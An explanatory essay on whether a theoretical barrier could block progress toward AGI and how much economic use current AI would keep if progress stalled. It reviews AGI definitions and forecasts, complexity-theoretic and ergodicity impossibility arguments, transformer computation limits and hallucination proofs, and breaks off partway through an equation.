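# Whether a theoretical barrier could delay AGI, and how much use of existing AI would remain if progress stalled

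## What a theoretical barrier and a stall in AI progress would mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Several companies are trying to build one, and forecasts of its arrival range from the next few years to the next century. Two questions underlie those forecasts. Could an unsolved scientific problem, rather than a shortage of chips, data or money, halt progress before AGI arrives? And if AI systems stopped improving, how much more use could the economy make of existing ones? People often argue about both at once and mean different things by "AGI" and "progress stalls".

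### How developers build a current system

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. They learn by adjusting a very large number of values, called weights. Developers build these systems in stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail.

In pre-training, the network is trained on enormous quantities of text, and often images and audio too. With text, it learns to predict what comes next. Each time a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve later predictions. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a base model with broad knowledge that isn't specialised for any particular task.

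Post-training shapes the base model for use. The most important technique here is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the algorithm strengthens whatever produced the high-scoring attempts. The scores can come from people or from automatic checks, such as whether code runs or an equation is correct. Automatic checks are one reason models have improved so fast at programming and mathematics.

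Developers then put the model inside an agent harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and a way to work through many steps. Bengio and colleagues call this scaffolding. Running the trained model to produce output is called inference. Many models now write out long chains of intermediate reasoning during inference, which uses more computing power. Inference normally doesn't change the weights, so a model that has worked on a firm's accounts for a month has the same weights as on the first day and can carry over only the notes the harness kept.

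### Why the definition of AGI moves the forecast

AGI has no agreed definition. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) cites one commentator who says no one will ever reach it, and Daniela Amodei, the president of the AI company Anthropic, who has speculated that some current models already amount to a kind of AGI. The two could agree on all the facts about those models and still disagree about whether they count as AGI.

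Arvind Narayanan is a computer scientist at Princeton University who, with Sayash Kapoor, developed AI as Normal Technology, a framework for thinking about AI's effects. In his conference keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), he sorts definitions of AGI into two main groups. One group is based on whether a system is humanlike across a range of mental abilities, and the other on whether it can do a range of economically valuable tasks.

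*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) belongs to the humanlike group. It scores AI systems on ten broad abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, each weighted 10%, with 100% set as the level of a well-educated adult. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. A system with that one gap cannot score above 90%, however much useful work it does. The researchers warn that the score does not directly predict automation.

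The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys experts, defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, while superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, expect it in 2047.

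Wording alone can shift a forecast date for AGI by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, discusses a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median respondent put even odds on "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047. For "full automation of labour", the median was 2116, 69 years later. The forecast on the site Metaculus was about 2033 in early 2026, under criteria that Sarma and colleagues consider a lower bar than most. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises those criteria as both too strict and too loose, because they require robotics, which a system for remote office work would not need, but omit the ability to pursue a long project. A date for AGI therefore means little without the definition behind it, and neither does a claim that a barrier stands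 in the way of AGI.

### Barriers, shortages and decisions

AI research has gone through "winters" before, periods when progress stalled. Sarma and colleagues list possible causes of another: a technical plateau, compute bottlenecks, tighter credit, public backlash and regulation.

A theoretical barrier is an obstacle that more computing power, data or money cannot remove, either because overcoming it requires a scientific idea nobody has or because the goal is impossible. A technical plateau could be a sign of such a barrier.

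A resource limit is a shortage of chips, electricity, training data or capital that slows progress even though the methods still work. Bengio and colleagues think bottlenecks in data or energy could plausibly slow or flatten progress before 2030. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects such a limit around the end of the decade. The computing power used to train the leading systems has grown more than fourfold a year. Patel (2025) argues in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* that this growth cannot continue for many more years, because of limits on chips, electricity and the share of national income that training can absorb.

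Backlash and regulation slow AI progress through a deliberate decision. In 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to make that decision and slow the improvement of leading models so that safety research and independent evaluation could catch up, The National reported.

The three also end differently. Building power stations and chip factories relieves a resource limit, and engineers can roughly estimate how long that will take. People who decide to slow down can reverse their decision. A barrier caused by a missing idea lasts until someone has that idea, and funders can hire more people to look for it but can't determine when they will find it.

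Telling a shortage from a barrier is harder than the definitions suggest. Developers have to go into a thousand different homes to teach robots to pick up dishes or fold laundry, which looks like a shortage of data, but Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, thinks the problem is the learning algorithm. A person can learn to operate the same robot by remote control with very little practice, so the hardware is good enough and a better algorithm would not need the thousand homes. If he is right, a barrier is causing the apparent shortage of data. Fast growth in computing power can also hide a barrier, because a wasteful method keeps improving as long as it gets more computing power. Patel expects that once that growth ends, progress will have to come mostly from better algorithms, and the chance of AGI in any given year will drop sharply.

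### Impossible, impossible this way, or not yet invented

"Theoretical barrier" covers claims of very different strength.

The strongest kind of theoretical barrier is a goal that is impossible in principle. In the AI as Normal Technology keynote, Narayanan gives the example of a precise weather forecast a year ahead. The atmosphere is chaotic, so tiny errors in today's measurements grow until the forecast is useless, and no computer can prevent this. Human forecasters can't either, so the example limits what a superhuman system could do but is not a barrier to AGI. An impossibility argument against AGI has to show that machines cannot do something that people can, and a few researchers claim to have such proofs.

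A weaker claim is that present methods cannot reach a goal at any scale. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, became superhuman at chess and Go through reinforcement learning on games against itself. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast why that success did not carry over to general systems. Two-player games with no hidden information suit reinforcement learning extremely well because every match produces a result to learn from. On a real-world task, a model that knows nothing about language or the world almost never succeeds, so it gets no reward to learn from. On this account, more computing power for self-play would not have helped, and researchers overcame the obstacle by pre-training models on text before using reinforcement learning.

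The remaining claim is that a goal is possible but the idea needed to reach it is missing. The usual example is continual learning, the ability to keep gaining lasting skills from experience after training ends. People do this every day, so it is possible, but Patel saw no obvious way to fit it into current models.

A sound proof of impossibility would be permanent, but a missing idea might be found next month or in fifty years. The field would probably look much the same the day before the discovery, whether it came soon or late.

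### Frozen models and frozen methods

A stall is a period of years in which the best AI systems do not become more capable. Any of the causes above could produce one. The economic effect depends on how much stops, and "stall" can refer to two different situations. With frozen models, developers train no new models, and only the use of existing ones can change. With frozen methods, developers can still apply known techniques to new data and tasks, but nobody finds new techniques.

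Suppose a model cannot yet do a firm's bookkeeping because, although it reads invoices well, it posts one in twenty to the wrong account. If models are frozen, the firm can still write clearer instructions, connect the model to its bank records and add a rule that rejects any entry that does not balance. These changes will remove some of the errors. The rest come from the model's weights, so an employee will have to keep catching them for as long as the stall lasts.

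If only methods are frozen, a developer can still train a model to do bookkeeping. The developer collects records of accountants at work, builds a practice environment from thousands of sets of books with known correct answers, and runs ordinary reinforcement learning until the error rate is low enough. Without any new method, the model can then do a job it couldn't do before, for this firm and for every other firm with similar books. Developers already work this way. Patel describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments in which models learn to navigate a web browser or write financial models in Excel.

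Cost limits this, so frozen methods leave the most room for further use in tasks that many firms share. Patel tells of a biologist whose work included judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher told the biologist that a model could easily learn to do this. Patel objects that it would not pay to build a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for that laboratory's next small task. The same holds for bookkeeping. Double entry is the same everywhere, so a developer can train a model to do it once and sell it many times. But only one firm needs to know that a certain customer always pays two invoices with one transfer, and a training run to teach a model that would cost more than the bookkeeper.

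Much of the argument about stalls comes from confusing frozen methods with frozen models. Trenton Bricken, another Anthropic researcher, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that white-collar work should be automated within five years "even if AI progress totally stalls". He was assuming frozen methods, because developers in his scenario keep collecting data for one job after another. Patel answered that less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. He was starting from the AI systems that existed then, which is the frozen-models case, but added that more data wouldn't change much.

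### Capability overhang and diffusion

If models stopped improving, new uses could come only from the capability overhang, the gap between what existing AI systems can do and what people use them for. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines it as the gap between what the systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries capture from them at scale. In *How countries can end the capability overhang*, Osborne, writing as head of OpenAI's programme for governments, instead uses the phrase for the gap between heavy users and everybody else. He reports that a typical power user draws on about seven times as much of the models' "thinking capabilities" as a typical user. Even if that gap closed completely, there could still be uses that even the heaviest users had not found.

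OpenAI sells the product in question, and the idea of an overhang has critics. Willison (2026), a software blogger, quotes the technology analyst Benedict Evans, to whom talk of a gap seems like a way to avoid admitting that the product has no clear fit with what customers want. If people cannot think of anything to do with a tool on an average day, the tool may be less useful than its test scores suggest. Narayanan shows how that could happen. An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, in which case a firm can hand over those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably three times in ten on any task, which he calls "pretty useless" for deployment. None of the agent benchmarks his team examined could distinguish between these two agents, so any estimate of the overhang based on benchmark scores has the same uncertainty.

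Diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and households after its invention, closes an overhang. AI as Normal Technology argues that better models lead to products, products find early adopters, and organisations then rebuild themselves around the technology, which takes decades. Factories took about 40 years to work out that electricity required a new layout, not just a new engine in the old place. Two forecasts that sound contradictory may therefore both come true. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045.

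A stall in capability would not stop diffusion. The National argues that after a pause, companies would still have a large backlog of worthwhile uses in fields such as finance and procurement. Patel doubts that slow diffusion explains much of the present gap, because firms constantly hire people and quickly get work from them, and a model that really matched a human worker would be even easier to bring in.

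### Four combinations

The two questions can be answered independently, because whether a barrier exists depends on ideas that nobody has had yet, while how much use remains depends on how well existing systems or methods fit the work that firms need done. Some people hold views at or near each of the four combinations of answers. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), for example, comes close to combining no barrier with little remaining use. It argues that today's algorithms would need a huge amount of data to automate the whole economy, and that the way forward is to have AI find better algorithms first.

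| | Large remaining use | Small remaining use |
|---|---|---|
| **Barrier** | AI as Normal Technology: humanlike AI is still a very long way off, but existing models can transform the economy over a couple of decades | Patel: models cannot learn on the job, and without that less than 25% of white-collar employment goes |
| **No barrier** | Douglas and Bricken on the Dwarkesh Podcast: progress continues, and current algorithms could automate white-collar work anyway, given the right data | Forethought: data needs hold today's algorithms back, but AI research will produce better ones |

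Losing nearly a quarter of white-collar jobs would be an enormous event, and it is "small" only compared with automating nearly all of them. Patel's barrier also may not last. In June 2025 he put even odds on AI learning on the job as well as a human by 2032. In his view, the inability to learn on the job both keeps the models short of AGI and keeps firms from employing them as staff, so it bears on both questions.

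## Arguments that general AI is impossible or intractable in principle

Two groups of researchers say they have shown that nobody can build AGI. A sound proof of this would be the strongest possible evidence of a theoretical barrier. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that training a human-like system on human data would take an astronomical amount of time. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) defend the thesis of their earlier book, that human minds belong to a class of systems that mathematics cannot adequately describe. Two older arguments, from Gödel's incompleteness theorem and from the "no free lunch" theorems of machine learning, also come up often in this debate.

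### The AI-by-Learning problem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data on how people behave in different situations and can use any machine learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. They also grant that human thought is a form of computation, so at least one program that behaves as people do must exist. They ask whether Ingenia can find such a program in a realistic amount of time.

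To make this precise, they write each situation *s* as a string of *n* binary digits and each behaviour *b* as another binary string. Of all the possible behaviours *B*, only some, the set *B<sub>s</sub>*, are ones a person might show in situation *s*. Ingenia's data are pairs (*s*, *b*) that she samples from a probability distribution *D*, which represents human behaviour. Given these samples and a size limit *K*, she has to find a program no larger than *K* whose algorithm *A* satisfies

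$$P\big(A(s)\text{ is one of the behaviours in }B_s\big) \;\ge\; \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \varepsilon(n)$$

The left side is the probability that *A* responds to a random situation in a way a person might. The fraction on the right is the success rate of guessing, and ε(*n*) is a small margin above it. If 4 of 16 possible behaviours are human-like, guessing works 25% of the time, and Ingenia has to do only slightly better. She also needs to succeed only with some probability δ(*n*), not on every attempt. Both ε(*n*) and δ(*n*) may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. For situations of 100 digits, a margin of 1/*n*², or 0.01 percentage points, would be enough.

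Van Rooij and colleagues claim that the problem is intractable even with this very low bar. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as *n*². For an input of 100 digits, a method that needs *n*² steps takes 10,000 steps. A method that needs 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps takes about 10<sup>30</sup>, or some 40,000 years on a machine that does a billion billion steps a second. Faster chips barely help, because every extra digit doubles the number of steps. Formally, they claim that AI-by-Learning is NP-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found a tractable method. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but this is unproved.

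### How the proof works

The proof is a reduction. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that anyone who could solve AI-by-Learning quickly could also quickly solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 to be intractable.

In Perfect-vs-Chance, the solver gets a size limit *k* and a way to sample pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a string of *n* digits and *y* is a single digit. The solver also gets a promise that either some efficient program of size *k* or less predicts *y* from *x* perfectly, or no program of that size beats a coin toss by more than a vanishingly small margin. The task is to say which is true. The two cases are far apart, but the number of candidate programs grows exponentially with *k*, and any of them could be the perfect one.

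Now suppose Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. She could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat each *x* as a situation and each *y* as a behaviour, and set *K* equal to *k*.
2. Run the fast method many times on samples, because any single run may fail.
3. Test each resulting program on fresh samples and keep the most accurate one.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect"; if not, answer "chance".

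If a perfect program exists, at least one run of the method will almost certainly produce a program that beats chance. If no small program beats chance, no run can produce one. All four steps are fast, so Ingenia would have a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance. This contradicts Hirahara's result, so the fast method cannot exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that anyone creating a system resembling a human mind in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely. They call current systems "decoys" that must go wrong in exponentially many situations, and say that if a system seems human-like, its testers have not tested it critically enough. They also rule out building a mind piece by piece. If engineers could quickly build language, perception and reasoning separately and then quickly join them, they would have a fast method for building the whole, and the theorem implies that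 no such method exists.

### Guerzhoy's objection

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy accepts the reduction as mathematics about learning in general but denies that it applies to people. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) argues that the proof changes the meaning of *D*. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce AI-by-Learning, *D* is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution that an efficient process could sample from. The change happens in Step 1 above, where Ingenia takes a method that works on human data and runs it on whatever data a Perfect-vs-Chance problem contains, with no guarantee that it will work on that data.

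If *D* may be any such distribution, the proof works, but it shows only that no method can quickly learn every pattern that an efficient program could produce, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. The reduction fails if *D* is human behaviour, the case in which the theorem would matter a great deal.

Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" in the proof with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs, to show that something must be wrong. Every step stays the same, because the only mathematical property van Rooij and colleagues give *D* is that it can be sampled efficiently. The proof would then imply that no machine can feasibly learn to classify ImageNet photographs, yet neural networks have done so since 2012. A similar substitution would also imply that a machine cannot learn to tell dark images from bright ones.

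The error resembles one that students make with the satisfiability problem, which asks whether some assignment of true and false can satisfy a list of logical conditions. The general problem is NP-hard, but a computer can solve it quickly if every condition involves at most two variables. The difficulty of a particular list therefore depends on its structure and can't be inferred from the general problem's hardness alone. Human behaviour has a lot of structure. Chess players follow the rules of chess, speakers mostly follow the grammar of their language, and natural images have regularities too.

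Blanc, Koch and colleagues constructed a family of patterns that no learner can master from a feasible number of examples if the examples may come from any distribution. But a learner can master the same family in polynomial time when the distribution must be one that can be sampled efficiently. This doesn't refute van Rooij and colleagues, whose proof already assumes efficient sampling. It does show that narrowing the set of allowed distributions can make an infeasible learning problem feasible, and human behaviour is a much narrower case than all efficiently sampled distributions.

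One way to repair the proof might be to argue that human behaviour contains unlearnable parts. A person with pen and paper can carry out an encryption algorithm, and nobody can feasibly learn to undo good encryption from examples. Guerzhoy replies that people have limited working memory and so write down intermediate steps, and that if the data include those steps, the learning problem may become much easier. If the data leave them out, the problem becomes artificial. No machine can predict the output of someone who encrypts messages with a secret random key, but neither can another person, and no job requires it. It is also unclear whether people carry out arbitrary algorithms at all. They may mostly use known ones, and the training data could already contain computer code for those.

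Another gap concerns inductive bias, the built-in tendency of every learning method to prefer some patterns over others. Convolutional networks, for example, learn well from photographs because their design suits the structure of natural images. A method with the right bias for human behaviour might succeed where a blind search would take longer than the age of the universe. Van Rooij's own presentation of the theorem seems to leave room for this. According to Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch studies site that reported on one of her talks, the result holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models". A suitable inductive bias is such an assumption.

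The group does not appear to have published a reply. Van Rooij and Guest repeat the claim in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* (*Current Directions in Psychological Science*, 2026) and add that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI through machine learning. Their preprint does not cite Guerzhoy. In a footnote to it, they concede that AI systems may predict or mimic human performance on "well-circumscribed tasks", but the proof does not distinguish these from general tasks, which is why the ImageNet substitution works. As it stands, the theorem gives no reason to expect a barrier or to rule one out, and Guerzhoy says explicitly that he has not shown human behaviour to be learnable.

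### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith argue that the obstacle to general AI is mathematical modelling rather than computing time. Computers execute algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models, so a computer can reproduce a system's behaviour only if someone, or some training process, can produce an adequate model of it. They call a human being in a natural and social environment a complex system, meaning one that keeps evolving, has interdependent parts, constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings, and cannot be described by a fixed set of possible states. They hold that mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes, and that conversation and adapting to new situations depend on the whole system working together.

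The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a very long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. For a quantity *X* that changes over time,

$$\lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T X(t)\,dt = E[X]$$

where the left side is the average over time and *E*[*X*] is the average over all cases. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the failure of this equality with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin toss multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average growth factor is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, so the players as a group gain 5% a round. But a single player who wins and loses equally often grows by √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95 a round, a loss of about 5%. If many people each start with $100, then after 100 rounds their expected wealth is about $13,000, while the typical player has about 50 cents.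 A few extremely lucky players account for the high average.

Machine learning also relies on estimating one average from another. Training reduces a model's average error on a finite set of examples, and developers use that figure to estimate its average error on future cases. The estimate is reliable only if future cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their environments are non-ergodic, so the future distribution always differs from the past one. They conclude that good results in training and testing guarantee nothing about later performance.

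The gamble is a poor example of something that mathematics cannot model. It is non-ergodic, but a few lines of code simulate it exactly, and the same mathematics that explains why players typically lose money also shows how they can avoid it. A player who stakes only a quarter of their wealth each round gains 12.5% on a win and loses 10% on a loss, so typical wealth grows by about 0.6% a round. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that this simple case can be modelled but say that it does not generalise to real complex systems. So non-ergodicity isn't what makes a system impossible to model, and the argument depends on their separate claim about complex systems.

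The lack of a guarantee also does not prove that general AI is impossible. Language models can usually summarise new emails, even though nearly all of them differ from every email in the training data, because they resemble those emails in the ways that matter. Researchers have to measure how far inputs can differ from the training data before a model fails. In *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, Fortnow (2026) even uses computational complexity theory to explain why machine learning can model complex systems. He argues that the data often come from distributions too complex to compute, and that models cope by producing simpler, computable distributions and treating the remaining complexity as probability. Similarly, a forecast of a 70% chance of rain is useful even though nobody can calculate the path of every air current.

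### Whether a machine would need a model of the brain

Physicalists object that brains are physical systems and that computers can simulate physical systems. The most ambitious version of this objection relies on the physicist David Deutsch's 1985 proposal that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. If he is right, such a computer could in principle simulate a brain, and the simulated brain would behave intelligently.

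As materialists, Landgrebe and Smith accept that the mind is physical, but they point out that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture. Even if it is true, they argue, a simulation has to start from the right equations and the exact initial state of around 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles, plus the environment that the brain is constantly reacting to. Nobody has such a model or could take the measurements. This is a good argument against trying to build AGI by copying a brain particle by particle. But they also say that a complex system's dynamics may be computable once known, so their claim becomes that people cannot obtain the model, which rules out only the methods that need one.

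They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one path through a non-ergodic process and would not predict an open environment. But one path would be enough for AGI. A simulated accountant who handled next year's invoices as well as the real one would be doing human-level work, even though neither could predict the economy.

A more basic objection is that a machine may not need a perfect model of the brain, or any model of it. Most forecasters define AGI by what a system can do, and chess programs beat every human player without modelling a grandmaster's brain. Landgrebe and Smith accept that partial models can be useful, and they describe language models as "very effective and efficient" in software engineering when people carefully review the output. They would reply that partial models always break down somewhere in an open-ended world. But human experts also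 fail somewhere, so Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that the machine's failures will always be worse, and non-ergodicity does not establish that.

The argument also seems to rule out human learning. A child learns from a limited sample of past experience and then has to cope with a future that differs from it. If a change in the distribution made reliable learning impossible, children could not learn either. Landgrebe and Smith agree that people cope. They write that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they define intelligence as this ability. So some physical systems can do it, and evolution produced them without anyone writing down their equations. Nobody writes down the equations that a neural network learns in training either. To block the comparison, Landgrebe and Smith would need to identify something that brains do and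 no trained system could do. Instead, they offer their view that people will never create mathematics able to model complex systems as a whole, whether by hand or through optimisation algorithms. This is the conclusion they set out to prove, though it may be true.

Much of their paper is about flaws in the benchmarks that companies use to show progress, but they concede that flawed tests would not prove AGI impossible. They make one testable prediction, that machines will fail on sequences absent from their training data if testers keep renewing the test material and keep it out of training.

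### Gödel's theorem and the no-free-lunch theorems

In 1961, the philosopher John Lucas argued that Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that minds are not machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). Gödel had shown that for any consistent system of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic, there is a true sentence that the rules cannot prove. Roughly, the sentence means "these rules cannot prove this sentence". A computer follows formal rules, so there is a truth it can't prove, while a human mathematician can apparently see that the sentence is true. The standard reply is that the sentence is true only if the rules are consistent. A mathematician can prove that the sentence is true if the rules are consistent, but a machine following those rules can prove that too. To conclude that the sentence is true, the mathematician would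 have to know that the rules are consistent, and nobody could check this for rules complicated enough to describe a human mind. People also contradict themselves, and Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to inconsistent systems. Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, a machine that could not prove its own Gödel sentence could still do practically every job.

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, concern the average performance of learning algorithms over all possible problems. Suppose an algorithm has to label a new photograph "cat" or "dog". For every conceivable world in which "cat" is correct, there is another with the same training data in which "dog" is correct. Averaged over all these worlds, every algorithm is right half the time. This doesn't make a general-purpose learner impossible, as some people conclude, because AGI has to work in only one world,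 where photographs of cats look alike. As Guerzhoy notes, a good model exists for any particular computable function. The theorems also apply to brains as much as to computers, so they don't show that people can learn anything machines can't.

### What a valid proof would have to show

Guerzhoy thinks someone could in principle try to prove that human behaviour is intractable to learn, but would first need a precise definition of "human-like" and a mathematical description of how people actually behave. Nobody has either. The proof would then have to show that this particular distribution of behaviour is hard to learn, whatever inductive bias a developer builds in, including biases nobody has thought of yet. If only part of human behaviour were unlearnable, the proof would also have to show that this part matters, since a system that cannot guess secret keys, for example, could still do office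 work.

To be a barrier to AGI, hardness would also have to appear at the input sizes that matter in practice. NP-hardness describes how the difficulty of the worst cases grows as inputs get longer. Engineers routinely solve large scheduling and circuit-design problems that are NP-hard in general, because the cases they meet are not the worst ones. Researchers have proved limits on what the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, can compute in a fixed number of steps, but those results concern only that design.

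A proof about learning from human behaviour would still be too narrow to rule out AGI, because imitation is only one way to build a capable system. AlphaZero learned without copying human games, and reinforcement learning on programming or mathematics rewards answers that pass a check, whether or not a person would have written them. An impossibility proof for AGI would have to cover these systems too, without also ruling out learning that humans are known to do, such as a child learning to talk.

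## The case that present methods lack a necessary idea

Many researchers think that AGI is possible but that larger versions of today's language models will never reach it. This is a weaker claim than van Rooij's or Landgrebe's, because a new idea would remove the obstacle. Critics often support it with mathematical proofs about the limits of language models. Those proofs depend on assumptions that developers can drop, so the case rests mostly on comparisons of how models and people learn.

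### How much a transformer computes per token

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To choose each token, a transformer passes the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, the same number for a hard question as for an easy one. Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, measured the computation in a small Llama model. It performed exactly 109,243,372,873 arithmetic operations on any 17-token input, whether a request to explain renewable energy or an algebra problem.

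A longer input requires more operations, but the model does them in parallel, and the number of layers doesn't grow. This matters when each step of a problem depends on the result of the previous one. Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and repeatedly swaps pairs of cups. The natural way to follow the ball is to update its position after every swap, and a long enough list of swaps requires more updates than the model has layers.

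*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) starts from earlier proofs that a transformer answering immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC<sup>0</sup>, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can solve. If standard but unproved conjectures hold, this class excludes tracking the shuffled cups and deciding whether a driver can get from one place to another through a network of one-way streets.

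The model can get around this limit by writing down intermediate steps. After each swap it writes the new order of the cups, and the next pass through the layers starts from there. The written text acts as memory, and every extra token adds another round of computation. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer writing *t* intermediate tokens can imitate *t* steps of a simple general-purpose computer. What it can solve therefore depends on how *t* grows with the length of the input, *n*:

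| Intermediate tokens | Problems the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC<sup>0</sup> |
| Proportional to log *n* | Slightly more at best, and still not the one-way streets |
| Proportional to *n* | Any problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve in one pass, such as the cups |
| A fixed power of *n* | Exactly the tractable problems, in the sense that van Rooij and colleagues use |

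The proofs describe an idealised transformer, with a simplified attention mechanism and a slightly non-standard way of normalising its internal values. They show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Merrill and Sabharwal also expect the longest chains to need too much computation to be practical on a large model. But that is a resource limit. Today's reasoning models already write long chains before they answer, so the bound on computation per token, though real, is not a barrier to AGI.

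### The argument in "Hallucination Stations"

Sikka and Sikka use the same bound to argue that language models and agents built on them cannot reliably do complex work. For an input of *N* tokens, each represented by *d* numbers, a model performs about *N*² × *d* operations. Some tasks, such as multiplying very large matrices or listing every possible string of a given length, need more steps than that. According to their theorem, if a prompt contains a task needing on the order of *n*³ steps or more, where *n* is smaller than *N*, the model "will unavoidably hallucinate". They add that a second agent can't reliably check the first one's work, because checking is often at least as hard as doing the task.

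The mistake is to treat the computation done for one token as the limit for a whole response. A model that writes a thousand tokens runs the calculation a thousand times, and Merrill and Sabharwal had already proved how much this adds to what a model can compute. Sikka and Sikka discuss reasoning models only briefly, saying that "intuitively" they do not expect the extra tokens to help. One of their reasons is that each token still has the same limit, but that doesn't limit the whole response. The other is that developers allow too few tokens for many complex tasks, but developers could allow more.

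The theorem also doesn't account for tools. As an example of a hard check, Sikka and Sikka say that confirming a route through 20 cities is the shortest means comparing it with about 10<sup>17</sup> alternatives, unless the checker uses approximations or other shortcuts. But an exact method known since 1962 needs only about 400 million steps for 20 cities, and an agent that can write and run a short program can use it. That method is infeasible for a few hundred cities, for people as well as machines, and delivery companies make do with good routes that may not be the shortest.

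Sikka and Sikka accept that several models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities", and they mention efforts to combine models with more rigorous software. That concession covers most agents in use, which already run programs and check results. The headline of Landymore's article in the magazine Futurism, *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*, omits the concession, though Landymore notes that the paper had not gone through peer review.

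### Why language models state falsehoods

A hallucination is a plausible statement that is false. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, prove that no language model can avoid them completely, using a technique that Georg Cantor invented in the nineteenth century to compare infinite sets. They list all the models in some large family as *h*<sub>0</sub>, *h*<sub>1</sub>, *h*<sub>2</sub> and so on, and all possible questions as *s*<sub>0</sub>, *s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>2</sub> and so on. Then they define a "true" answer *f* to each question so that

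$$f(s_i) \neq h_i(s_i)\quad\text{for every } i$$

Model 0 is wrong about question 0, model 1 about question 1, and so on, so every model on the list is wrong about at least one question. A variation on the construction makes each model wrong about infinitely many questions. The same holds for larger models and better prompts, because the list can also include them.

Xu and colleagues' proof defines the correct answers so that the models get them wrong, so it doesn't follow that a model must be wrong about chemistry or tax law. The same method works against any procedure a computer could carry out. If human thought is such a procedure, as van Rooij and colleagues assume, the method works against people too, so the proof can't show that machines will fall short of them. Errors can also be infinite in number but rare, as *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*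 (2025) argues. There are infinitely many multiples of a billion, but someone picking whole numbers at random would almost never pick one.

Xu and colleagues state some exceptions. Their main theorem covers models that learn only from examples of questions and answers, so it does not apply to a model that consults a database or uses a calculator. A model that always declines to answer also never hallucinates, but it is not very useful.

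A more informative result concerns how often models make things up. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that pre-training produces falsehoods even if the training text contains none. They compare writing true statements with an easier task, telling true statements from false ones. Take a collection that is half genuine statements and half random errors. A language model can sort it by labelling a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

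$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

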